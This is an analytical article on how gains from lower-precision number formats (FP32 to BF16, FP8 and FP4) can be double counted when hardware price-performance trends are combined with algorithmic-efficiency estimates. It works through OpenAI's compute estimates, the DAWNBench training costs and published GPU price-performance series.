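# Double counting of precision gains in hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress estimates

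## How precision enters hardware and algorithmic measures of AI progress

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly multiply two growth rates. The hardware rate measures how many more arithmetic operations a dollar buys each year. The algorithmic rate measures how many fewer operations a developer needs each year to train a model to a given level of performance. Their product is the rate of improvement in the models that a fixed budget can buy.

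Part of the growth in hardware speed has come from storing each number in fewer bits. An AI chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and language models still work fairly well with the lower precision. The gain depends on both hardware and software, because chip makers have to build circuits for the shorter numbers and developers have to find ways to train models with them. Analysts can therefore include it in the hardware trend, the algorithmic trend, both or neither, depending on how they measure each one. If both trends include it, multiplying them together counts the gain twice.

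Common estimates put progress at about 1.3× a year for hardware and about 3× a year for algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses these rates, which together make 3.9× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gets nearly the same pair from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a test. It treats the match with the rate for training as agreement between two measurements. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can lower a price without lowering a count of operations. The two estimates of about 3× may therefore include different gains.

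### Number formats and the speed of chips

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, and the rest, the mantissa, hold the digits. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a number can take and the mantissa bits set how fine the steps are, as *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) explains. A number format sets how many bits each part gets. FP32 is 32 bits long, with 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, which Google introduced, is also 16 bits long but keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32, so it covers the same range with only 7 mantissa bits. NVIDIA (2022) described two FP8 layouts when it announced its H100 chip. One has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, for values that need finer steps, and the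 other has 5 and 2, for values that need more range. FP4 has four bits and can represent at most 16 different values. "Precision" below means the total number of bits per value.

An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, whatever their length in bits. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The literature uses both terms loosely. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) points out that hardware makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, while computer-vision papers count the pair as one, so their counts can differ by a factor of two even at the same precision.

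Lower-precision numbers need smaller multiplier circuits. A multiplier works like long multiplication, with one elementary product for each pair of digits, so its size grows roughly with the square of the mantissa length. Counting the implicit leading 1, FP32 has a 24-bit mantissa and needs 24 × 24 = 576 elementary products, while BF16 has an 8-bit mantissa and needs only 64. Designers can therefore fit many more BF16 multipliers on the same area of silicon. The whole arithmetic unit shrinks by less than a factor of nine because it also has to add the products, and chips tend to do this at higher precision. The H100's FP8 circuits, for example, add in FP16 or FP32.

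Lower precision also reduces the amount of data that has to move between memory and the arithmetic units. Halving the bits per value doubles the number of values that the same connection carries each second. This helps because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, has grown more slowly than peak speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI's study of 47 AI chips, found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.

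Dedicated matrix units also complicate comparisons between number formats. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and since its V100 chip NVIDIA has included circuits for that one job, called tensor cores. Short formats reach their high speeds on these cores, so switching from FP32 to a short format usually also means switching to tensor cores. NVIDIA's specification of the H100 gives 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary FP32 and 1,979 trillion for FP8 on the tensor cores, excluding a doubling that I explain below. The shorter format accounts for only part of this 30-fold difference. TF32, a 19-bit format that takes FP32 inputs and truncates them, already reaches about 495 trillion on the tensor cores, so moving from TF32 to FP8 gives a factor of 4. Epoch AI's averages across chips, about 8× for FP16 and 13× for 8-bit integers on tensor cores relative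 to FP32, also combine the effects of shorter formats and tensor cores.

These figures are peak throughputs, the highest rate a chip's specification gives for each format. They leave out the doubling from sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when they fall in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's table lists 3,958 trillion operations per second in FP8 for a model that uses sparsity, and the ordinary "dense" rate is half that.

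IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* attributes training's tolerance for low precision to redundancy in language models, which perform so many overlapping computations that the final output is often the same at full and reduced precision. This tolerance has limits, and developers rarely convert everything. The H100 has a component that switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer, so "training in FP8" generally means training partly in FP8.

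### From dollars to effective compute

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the budget yields a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Hardware determines the first function and algorithms determine the second, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). This holds only if *b* is the same quantity in both functions. Precision fits this scheme awkwardly, because Pilz and colleagues list low-precision formats among the sources of better hardware price-performance, but in a footnote they cite the shift from FP32 to 16-bit and 8-bit tensor cores as an advance that mixes hardware and software.

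Price-performance is peak throughput per dollar of chip price. Multiplying it by a chip's working life in seconds gives operations per dollar. For example, a chip that cost $30,000 and ran continuously at its BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second for two years would deliver about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The price is invented, and two years is the period over which Epoch AI spreads a chip's purchase price.

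A trend in price-performance or in speed needs a rule about formats. A fixed-format series measures every chip in the same one. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, does this with 16-bit operations, finds growth of 36% a year, and treats new formats and tensor cores as additional improvements. A lowest-format series measures each chip in the lowest-precision format it supports. The choice matters a lot for a single generation of chips. By NVIDIA's preliminary figures the H100 was 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, with both in BF16, and 6.4 times as fast with the H100 in FP8 and the A100 in FP16, its fastest 16-bit rate. (If the series also admits 8-bit integers, which the A100 already supported, the step from A100 to H100 is 3.2 again, and the jump for 8 bits lands on an earlier chip.)

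Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves, and it is always below 100%. Epoch AI puts the usual range for AI training at 20% to 70%, depending on the model's size and how the developer spreads it across chips. A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which number format the peak refers to.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared the number of operations needed in successive years to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. They also observed that hardware gains and algorithmic gains multiply, which is the premise of every forecast discussed here. Their estimate is operation-based, meaning that it counts operations and ignores their precision. A time-based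 estimate counts chip-hours, or elapsed time on given hardware, so it also includes anything that makes the same operations run faster, such as better compilers or shorter number formats.

Effective compute joins the two trends. It is the number of operations performed, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If developers need half as many operations each year for the same result, effective compute doubles every 12 months even on an unchanged budget of operations; *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that for image classification the doubling took about nine months. Written out in full:

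effective compute = dollars × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

The first three terms multiply to the operations that a run performs. The fourth converts them into base-year operations.

### One change of format

If a developer moves a training run from BF16 to FP8 on a chip that supports both, the dollar term stays the same and the other three all change.

Lowering precision raises peak operations per dollar by a factor *r*, which varies by chip. On the H100, *r* is 2 for the step from 16 to 8 bits. NVIDIA's specification of its newer Rubin chip lists 4,000 trillion operations per second in BF16, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion for training in NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format. On Rubin, *r* is therefore about 4.4 for the step from 16 to 8 bits and 2 for the step from 8 to 4 bits.

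Utilisation changes by a factor *u*, usually below 1, because only part of the work speeds up. Suppose matrix multiplication takes three quarters of each training step, and communication between chips and arithmetic that stays at higher precision take the rest. Doubling the speed of the matrix part shortens the step to 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 of its old length. The chip then performs 1.6 times as many operations per second, while its peak rate has doubled, so *u* = 0.8.

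Algorithmic efficiency, measured in operations, changes by a factor *q*. Coarser rounding adds noise, which may take more training to offset. If reaching the old performance takes about 5% more operations, *q* is about 0.95.

The true gain is *r* · *u* · *q* = 2 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.52, so a run that took 1,000 chip-hours in BF16 takes 658 in FP8. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured values depend on the model, the chip and the training recipe.

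### The four combinations

An analyst who combines published trends rarely sees *r*, *u* and *q* separately. He or she takes a hardware series from one source and an algorithmic estimate from another, assumes that utilisation stays constant, and multiplies. For the change of format above, the possible results are these:

| Hardware series | Algorithmic estimate | Hardware factor | Algorithmic factor | Product |
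|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format | Operation-based | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest-format | Operation-based | 2 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Fixed-format | Time-based | 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Lowest-format | Time-based | 2 | 1.52 | 3.04 |

The precision gain does not appear when a fixed-format hardware series is combined with an operation-based algorithmic estimate. The hardware series compares chips in BF16, so it does not change. The operation count rises slightly because of *q*, so the product of the two measures shows a small loss.

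Replacing the hardware series with a lowest-format one introduces *r* and gives 1.9, which is a quarter too high. The excess comes from assuming constant utilisation, not from double counting. An analyst who measured utilisation against the FP8 peak would include the missing factor of 0.8 and get 1.52.

Ignoring precision when counting operations does not by itself cause double counting. An operation-based estimate treats an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as equal, so moving the same run to FP8 leaves the count almost unchanged. The speed-up therefore does not enter the algorithmic term, and the hardware term can include it once.

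A time-based estimate does include the speed-up, because it measures the full 1.52-fold gain, from 1,000 chip-hours to 658. A fixed-format hardware series adds nothing to that, so the combined figure is correct. Using a lowest-format series instead gives a product of 3.04, which is too high by a factor of exactly *r* because it counts the precision gain twice. A forecast that repeats this double count at each new format compounds the error.

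Utilisation can also cause double counting, though less obviously. Suppose the BF16 run above achieved 40% of the H100's BF16 peak, or 396 trillion operations per second. With *u* = 0.8, the FP8 run achieves 32% of the FP8 peak, or 633 trillion. Dividing this by the BF16 peak instead gives 64%, so utilisation appears to have risen by a factor of 1.6. Combined with a fixed-format series and an operation-based estimate, this factor supplies the speed-up they omit, giving 1 × 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52. Combined with a time-based estimate, it counts the speed-up a second time and gives 2.43, even though the calculation uses no lowest-format series. The error would be easier to notice on Rubin, where an FP8 run at 32% of its own peak would be at 140% of the BF16 peak.

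Some estimates of algorithmic progress are remainders, meaning what is left of a total gain after dividing out hardware progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of reaching a given test score with open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, so competition keeps margins thin. It divides that decline by the decline in hardware prices and interprets the remainder, about 3× a year, as the contribution of algorithms. The remainder includes whatever the hardware series leaves out. In the example, dividing the total gain of 1.52 by a fixed-format series leaves 1.52, while dividing it by a lowest-format series leaves 0.76. Multiplying either remainder by the hardware series used to calculate it restores the correct total, but multiplying by the other series causes an error. Multiplying 1.52 by the lowest-format gain of 2 counts the precision gain twice, and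 multiplying 0.76 by the fixed-format factor of 1 makes a real gain look like a loss.

### Formats that chips support and developers do not yet use

A lowest-format series has a second problem, even with an operation-based estimate. It includes the gain from a new format as soon as a chip supports it, whether or not anyone trains in it. Epoch AI notes that training often stays at higher precision because of the trade-off with accuracy. If a developer buys H100s and keeps training in BF16, the true gain from FP8 is a factor of 1 (no gain), but the lowest-format series has already risen by a factor of 2.

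The measured hardware gain can vary widely with the number format. From the H100 to Rubin, peak throughput rises 4.0 times in BF16, 8.8 times in FP8, and 17.7 times between each chip's lowest-precision format. A developer who trains in BF16 on both chips gains at most a factor of 4.0. The 17.7-fold gain is available only to a developer who trained in FP8 on the H100 and has made 4-bit training work on Rubin.

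Delayed adoption can also put the two counts of the same precision gain in different years. The lowest-format hardware series rises in the year the chip comes out. A time-based estimate of algorithmic progress rises when developers change their training runs, perhaps years later and in a year when the hardware series may not move at all. An analyst who looks for a jump in both trends at once will then miss the double count. Dating the gain correctly requires a record of the format each training run used, which chip specifications do not contain.

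## OpenAI's compute and efficiency estimates, 2018 to 2020

An early estimate of effective compute combined results from two OpenAI publications. In the first, OpenAI counted the operations in the largest training runs since 2012. In the second, it measured how many fewer operations newer image classifiers needed to match an old one. Both counts ignore number formats, so their product includes the precision gain once, as extra operations performed. In the second publication, OpenAI also divided the growth in operations between better hardware and higher spending, a step that can mistakenly count part of the precision gain as higher spending.

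### Counting operations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers well-known training runs from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. Over that period, the number of operations in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

One of OpenAI's two methods was to count training operations directly, which it did when a paper described its network in enough detail. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one image. OpenAI doubled this to count both operations, tripled it to include the pass that corrects the network's weights, and multiplied by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the data. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

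When a paper left out those details, OpenAI estimated compute from how long the chips ran. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed that training used 33% of the peak, which again gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI reported that the two methods often agree well, though it aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

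In a footnote preserved in an archived copy of the essay, OpenAI says it counts any addition or multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision", which makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. A 16-bit multiplication in 2017 therefore counts the same as a 32-bit multiplication in 2012.

This rule is easy to follow when counting operations directly. The chip-time method, however, uses the chip's peak throughput, which depends on the number format. The choice of format made little difference in OpenAI's worked examples, because all the GPUs in them predate tensor cores, but it matters a great deal for the V100, which has them. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) gives the V100's peak as 15.7 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 125 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. At an assumed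 utilisation of 33%, using the 16-bit peak gives about eight times as many operations for the same chip-hours as using the FP32 peak. An analyst who chooses the wrong peak can therefore get the count badly wrong, even though the count ignores precision.

### Matching AlexNet with fewer operations

Hernandez and Brown trained public re-implementations of newer networks until each matched AlexNet, which put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The ratio is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

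Their figure for AlexNet is close to the 0.75 billion that OpenAI had before doubling, so they appear to count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. This doesn't affect the ratio, because the convention is the same for every network.

The result is more sensitive to how long each network trains. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of each training step, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. These choices change the result as much as a typical change of number format does. Later studies fit regressions to many models, so they depend less on any single pair of networks.

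Hernandez and Brown say they leave out "gains from being able to use lower precision computation". They list this among the reasons their estimate of 44 may be too low, along with better use of GPUs and faster low-level GPU code. They therefore treat lower precision as a kind of algorithmic progress, which is defensible. Coleman and colleagues point out that a network doesn't train properly if its numbers are simply cut to 16 bits. Developers got around this with loss scaling, which multiplies the training error by a constant so that small corrections to the weights do not round to zero. At the time, training in 8 bits still generally failed.

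### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

To estimate the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold increase in compute by an algorithmic gain of 25 and got 7.5 million. They used 25 instead of 44 because the 44-fold gain relied on EfficientNet, which came out in 2019. The best network available in 2018, a version of ShuffleNet, took 20 passes through the training data at 0.14 billion operations per image.

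Hernandez and Brown describe the product of the compute and efficiency estimates as more speculative than the rest of their paper. It compares the operations developers used in 2018 with those they would have needed to reach the same capabilities by scaling up 2012 models. Hernandez and Brown think an efficiency factor of 25 is probably too low for this purpose. They found a 61-fold efficiency gain in machine translation over three years, and they argue that the ideas that first make a capability possible may save far more compute than later refinements do.

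The 7.5 million figure does not double count precision gains. If 16-bit numbers let a developer perform twice as many operations on the same budget, OpenAI's count of operations rises, but the algorithmic factor hardly changes.

Correcting the algorithmic factor for the omission that Hernandez and Brown list, and then multiplying it by the growth in compute, would count the precision gain twice. Raising 25 to 50 because 16-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, and then multiplying by 300,000, gives 15 million, but the 300,000 already includes the extra operations. The correction does make sense for estimating how much cheaper it became to train a model as good as AlexNet, but only if the accompanying hardware trend uses a fixed number format.

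### Faster chips counted as spending

Hernandez and Brown also divided the 300,000 into two parts. For hardware they used Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They labelled the rest money and parallelisation, meaning more chips and better ways of using many at once. Six years of two-year doublings give a factor of 8, which leaves 300,000 / 8 = 37,500. (OpenAI gives the Moore's law factor as 7, and that would leave about 43,000.)

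The 37,500 figure covers all growth beyond a two-year doubling, including longer training runs, higher utilisation and any improvement in chips beyond Moore's law.

Comparing AlexNet's GTX 580 with the V100 suggests how large that last part could be. The V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second is 79 times the GTX 580's 1.58 trillion. Faster FP32 arithmetic accounts for a factor of about 10, and moving to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores accounts for a factor of 8. If a developer replaced each GTX 580 with one V100 and used the same share of its peak for the same number of days, the run would perform 79 times as many operations. Dividing by 8 for Moore's law would leave a factor of about 10 attributed to money and parallelisation, even though the number of chips had not changed.

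This is an illustration and does not correct the 37,500. As with the H100, the peak figures combine the effects of tensor cores and the shorter format. The V100's tensor cores also mix formats, multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in FP32, as *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) explains.

Some of the V100's extra speed over the GTX 580 came from spending more, since the GTX 580 was a gaming card and the V100 a far more expensive data-centre chip. Speed per dollar therefore grew more slowly than speed per chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* estimates that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a factor of about 5.4 over six years, less than Moore's law predicts.

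Training runs also got less speed from the tensor cores than their peak performance would allow. Coleman and colleagues profiled an image classifier trained in 16-bit arithmetic on V100s and found that about 85% of the time was spent on parts of the program that did not use the tensor cores. Even infinitely fast tensor cores would have shortened that run by at most about 15%. OpenAI associates the largest runs of 2016 and 2017 with specialised hardware such as TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the V100's ratios do not apply to that hardware.

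The precision gain therefore cannot be calculated from the 37,500 figure. Even the full factor of 8 would account for only three of that figure's roughly fifteen doublings, so OpenAI's view that growth came mainly from using and paying for more chips still looks right.

Whether growth is attributed to spending or to faster arithmetic matters for forecasts, however. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the researcher Ryan Carey's argument that spending must account for most of the growth, because the operations in the largest training runs double 4 to 12 times as fast as the operations a dollar buys. Even the largest companies, the argument goes, cannot keep raising spending at that rate. If some of the apparent spending was instead faster arithmetic, budgets had grown less than the argument assumes and could keep growing for longer. But the gains from shorter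 number formats are also limited, since developers can halve 16 bits only a few times. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the operations used to train frontier language models have grown 5-fold a year since 2020, compared with roughly 10-fold a year in OpenAI's series.

Estimating costs in dollars does not automatically solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) finds that costs grew about 3.2-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The estimate combines operation counts with GPU price-performance, so it still depends on which number format the price-performance data use.

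A forecaster can also double count by treating the factor of 37,500 left after dividing out Moore's law as growth in spending, then replacing the Moore's law factor of 8 with the 79-fold gain in peak speed. The product is about 3 million, ten times the growth in operations that OpenAI measured. Multiplying by the algorithmic factor of 25 then gives 74 million instead of 7.5 million.

### What the DAWNBench prices include

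Hernandez and Brown compare their operation counts with prices from DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford's DAWN project ran from 2017 to 2020. Entrants trained an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy as quickly or cheaply as they could. The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for nearly the same accuracy fell by only a factor of 10. They attribute the difference to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation, and do not list precision separately.

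Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the competition's leaderboard, lists the model, hardware and cost of each entry. The last column of the table below combines the leaderboard with other evidence about the number formats.

| Date | Model | Hardware | Hours | Cost | Format of most multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 323 | $2,323.39 | Probably FP32 |
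| Oct 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 244 | $1,112.64 | Probably FP32 |
| Mar 2018 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | 12.4 | $82.07 | Almost certainly BF16 |
| Apr 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 3.0 | $72.40 | FP16 |
| Sep 2018 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | 2.7 | $12.60 | Almost certainly BF16 |
| Aug 2019 | ResNet-50 | 4 GTX 1080 Ti GPUs | 12.7 | $19.00 | Unknown, no tensor cores |

The $12.60 entry dates from September 2018, a year later than Hernandez and Brown report. The leaderboard does not give its number format, but it almost certainly used 16-bit arithmetic because it ran on Google's Cloud TPU v2, whose matrix unit multiplies in BF16 and adds in FP32, according to *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019), a set of slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips. Coleman and colleagues confirm that the V100 entry of April 2018, by a team from the teaching and research group fast.ai, used 16-bit training.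 The M60 and K80 GPUs of the first entries had no fast 16-bit arithmetic, so the 184-fold fall almost certainly includes the effect of a change in number format.

The 184-fold fall in training cost does not include the 10-fold fall in operations, which was measured from ResNet-50 to the later EfficientNet. The $12.60 entry still trained a ResNet-50, so dividing 184 by 10 does not isolate the contribution of hardware and prices.

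The TPU entries allow a better breakdown. From March to September 2018, the cost on a Cloud TPU fell from $82.07 to $12.60, a factor of 6.5, and the number format almost certainly didn't change. Training time fell by a factor of 4.5 and the hourly price by a factor of 1.4. Much of the time saving came from changes that fast.ai had introduced to the training procedure. Google Cloud (2018) reports that adopting them cut a TPU run from 8.9 hours to 3.5.

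This leaves a factor of 28 between the $2,323 entry and the first TPU entry. Part of it comes from the smaller model. OpenAI counts about 11.4 billion multiply-add pairs per image for ResNet-152, and Hernandez and Brown count 3.86 billion for ResNet-50, a ratio of about 3. If both runs made the same number of passes through the data, the other changes, including the chip, number format, rental price and utilisation, account for the remaining factor of about 10. That remaining factor is below 5 if the comparison starts from the cheaper K80 entry of the same month.

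Utilisation alone could explain much of this. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) finds that the TPU ran ResNet-50 at 45% of its peak, while some GPU entries ran at a tenth of theirs. In the same paper, removing optimisations one at a time from the best entry on CIFAR10, a smaller image task, showed that its speed depended on 16-bit arithmetic and several other changes.

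Cost estimates also vary with the price used. Fast.ai's account of its April 2018 entry, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), puts the cost at about a third of the official $72.40, because the competition did not use the price the team had paid. Both figures cover the same operations in the same number format.

The GTX 1080 Ti entry is the clearest sign that most of the fall in cost did not depend on 16-bit matrix hardware. These gaming cards have no tensor cores, yet the run cost $19.00, 122 times less than the $2,323 entry. The comparison cannot be used to measure the precision gain, because the run came a year after the $12.60 entry and its four cards rented for a total of only $1.50 an hour.

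## GPU price-performance measured in one number format and across formats

Published estimates of how fast GPUs improve per dollar range from about 15% to about 58% a year. They differ because analysts include different chips, use different prices, and measure speed in different number formats. The format is not always clear from a trend's label. A trend labelled "FP16" may switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers partway through. It may also include tensor cores, which make 16-bit arithmetic several times faster without reducing the number of bits.

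### Speed per dollar in FP32

*2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) gives the slowest estimate. AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from a site that appears to draw on Amazon, Newegg and eBay. It adjusted the prices for inflation, discarded the lowest 5% in each short period, and tracked the lowest remaining price per unit of FP32 speed. From 2011 to 2020 that price fell about 13% a year, a rate that would cut it tenfold in 17 years. Operations per dollar therefore grew about 15% a year.

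AI Impacts also used manufacturers' release prices and found that price-performance improved tenfold in 12.5 years, or 20% a year. It preferred market prices because they include price drops on older GPUs. Cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but this does not explain the slow trend, since the data up to 2016 show a tenfold improvement in 16 years.

Epoch AI's 2022 study, the source of the 2.46-year doubling time above, finds growth more than twice as fast, about 33% a year. It covers 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, with prices from two older datasets. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI fitted a line through all the GPUs, while AI Impacts followed the best value at each date. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance each month, growth slowed to 26% a year, a doubling time of 2.95 years.

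Epoch AI's study also quotes AI Impacts' results with different numbers. Its comparison table gives tenfold falls in 14.7 years for FP32, 10.0 for FP16 and 6.1 for FP16 fused multiply-add, a category that depends on tensor cores. AI Impacts' conclusion gives 17, 10 and 5 years. Neither 14.7 nor 6.1 appears in AI Impacts' summary table, for release prices or market prices, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Using Epoch AI's figures gives annual price-performance growth of 17% instead of 15% for FP32, and 46% instead of 58% for FP16 fused multiply-add.

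In 2023 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for 33 chips that researchers use for machine learning, and found that FP32 operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, an increase of 39% a year. It used release prices adjusted for inflation. For chips that customers can only rent, such as Google's TPUs, it estimated a price from Google Cloud's July 2023 prices, assuming a 40% profit margin. Because the sample is small, the doubling time is uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9 years.

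Epoch AI warns that measuring price-performance in FP32 is biased against specialised AI chips. The card with the best FP32 price-performance in its 2023 data is a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. It performs 61 trillion FP32 operations per second, nearly as many as the H100's 67 trillion. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 reaches 990 trillion on its tensor cores and the AMD card only about 120 trillion. An FP32 series therefore shows the two chips as nearly equal in speed and omits the 16-bit speed that H100 buyers mostly pay for.

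Two further estimates are close to Epoch AI's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and finds that FP32 speed per dollar grew 31% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues used release prices without adjusting for inflation, and left about a third of the chips out of this calculation because they could not find reliable prices. They also report that the economist Martin Baily and co-authors found the price of a unit of FP32 speed falling 24% a year across a broad range of GPUs, which is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in operations per dollar.

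### Speed per dollar in 16 bits

AI Impacts found that the price of ordinary FP16 performance fell tenfold in about 10 years, while the price of FP16 fused multiply-add performance fell tenfold in about 5. A fused multiply-add does a multiplication and the addition after it as one instruction. Tensor cores perform only this kind of operation, so in practice AI Impacts' label means FP16 speed with tensor cores wherever a chip has them. The fused multiply-add series includes every chip in the ordinary FP16 series but lists higher speeds for those with tensor cores.

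Both series use 16 bits, so shorter number formats don't explain the faster trend. AI Impacts notes that certain GPUs with tensor cores improved on existing ones by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 3.2. Spread over the five years of data, from 2015 to the start of 2020, that is about 26% a year. The ordinary FP16 trend is also 26% a year, and the two compound to about 58% a year, the growth rate of the faster series. This one hardware improvement is therefore large enough to account for the whole gap.

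In its 2022 study, Epoch AI instead suspects that AI Impacts got its fast result because following the cheapest chips left it with only nine data points, too few for a reliable trend. This is a fair criticism of the precise figure, but AI Impacts used the same method for ordinary FP16 and got a trend half as steep, so the method alone probably does not explain the difference.

Epoch AI found that FP16 price-performance doubles every 2.30 years according to its tables, or 2.32 according to its text. This is about 35% a year, close to the FP32 rate, and Epoch AI concludes that the two formats have probably improved at similar rates. The evidence is thin, because only 91 GPUs had both a price and an FP16 speed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, or from 51% down to 21% a year. Epoch AI had also removed the FP16 figures of 20 GPUs that were about 60 times slower in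 FP16 than in FP32, because it suspected errors in the data.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend is faster, with performance per dollar growing 41% a year. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used each chip's FP32 speed for the earlier years. They used tensor-core speeds from 2017. The series therefore includes one halving of precision and the arrival of tensor cores, both near the middle of the period. Their FP32 trend has a similar break in 2020, because they count TF32 on tensor cores as FP32 from that year.

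| Series | Chips | Prices | Format | Growth in operations per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 2011–2020 | Market | FP32 | 15% |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 2015–2020 | Market | FP16 | 26% |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 2015–2020 | Market | FP16, with tensor cores | 58% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Two older datasets | FP32 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 of the same GPUs | Two older datasets | FP16 | 35% |
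| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | Release or adjusted rental | FP32 | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Release, no inflation adjustment | FP32, with TF32 from 2020 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Release, no inflation adjustment | FP32, then FP16 from 2016 | 41% |

Trends in speed alone can differ considerably from trends in price-performance because data-centre GPUs have become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while release prices rose about 15% a year. A forecaster who uses the 62% as if it were price-performance overstates the hardware gain by about 15% a year, even before accounting for precision.

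Epoch AI's current 16-bit trend, 36% a year, also measures only speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their figure is much higher. Epoch AI includes around 170 devices, some rarely used, from many makers, and it separates tensor-core speeds from ordinary ones. They argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip, so analysts should treat them as one series. Pooling the speeds and separating them are both defensible, but only pooling counts the speedup from the introduction of tensor cores as annual growth.

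Epoch AI's data does not fully separate ordinary FP16 speeds from tensor-core speeds, though. For the H100, its table lists 130 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP16 and 990 trillion on tensor cores. For NVIDIA's newer B200, it lists 2,200 trillion under both headings, and AMD's MI300X also has one figure for both. The ordinary column appears to contain tensor-core speeds for some recent chips. If Epoch AI fitted its trend to that column, these entries steepen the trend, and the 36% includes a little of the tensor-core gain.

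### How much faster one chip runs in a shorter format

Comparing formats on the same chip removes the effects of price and of general progress in chip-making. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI divided each chip's peak throughput in a shorter format by its FP32 peak. The average speed-ups were about 5 times for TF32, 8 for FP16 on tensor cores, 13 for 8-bit integers (INT8) and 18 for 4-bit integers (INT4). The H100 had larger speed-ups than average, at about 7 times for TF32, 15 for FP16 and 30 for INT8.

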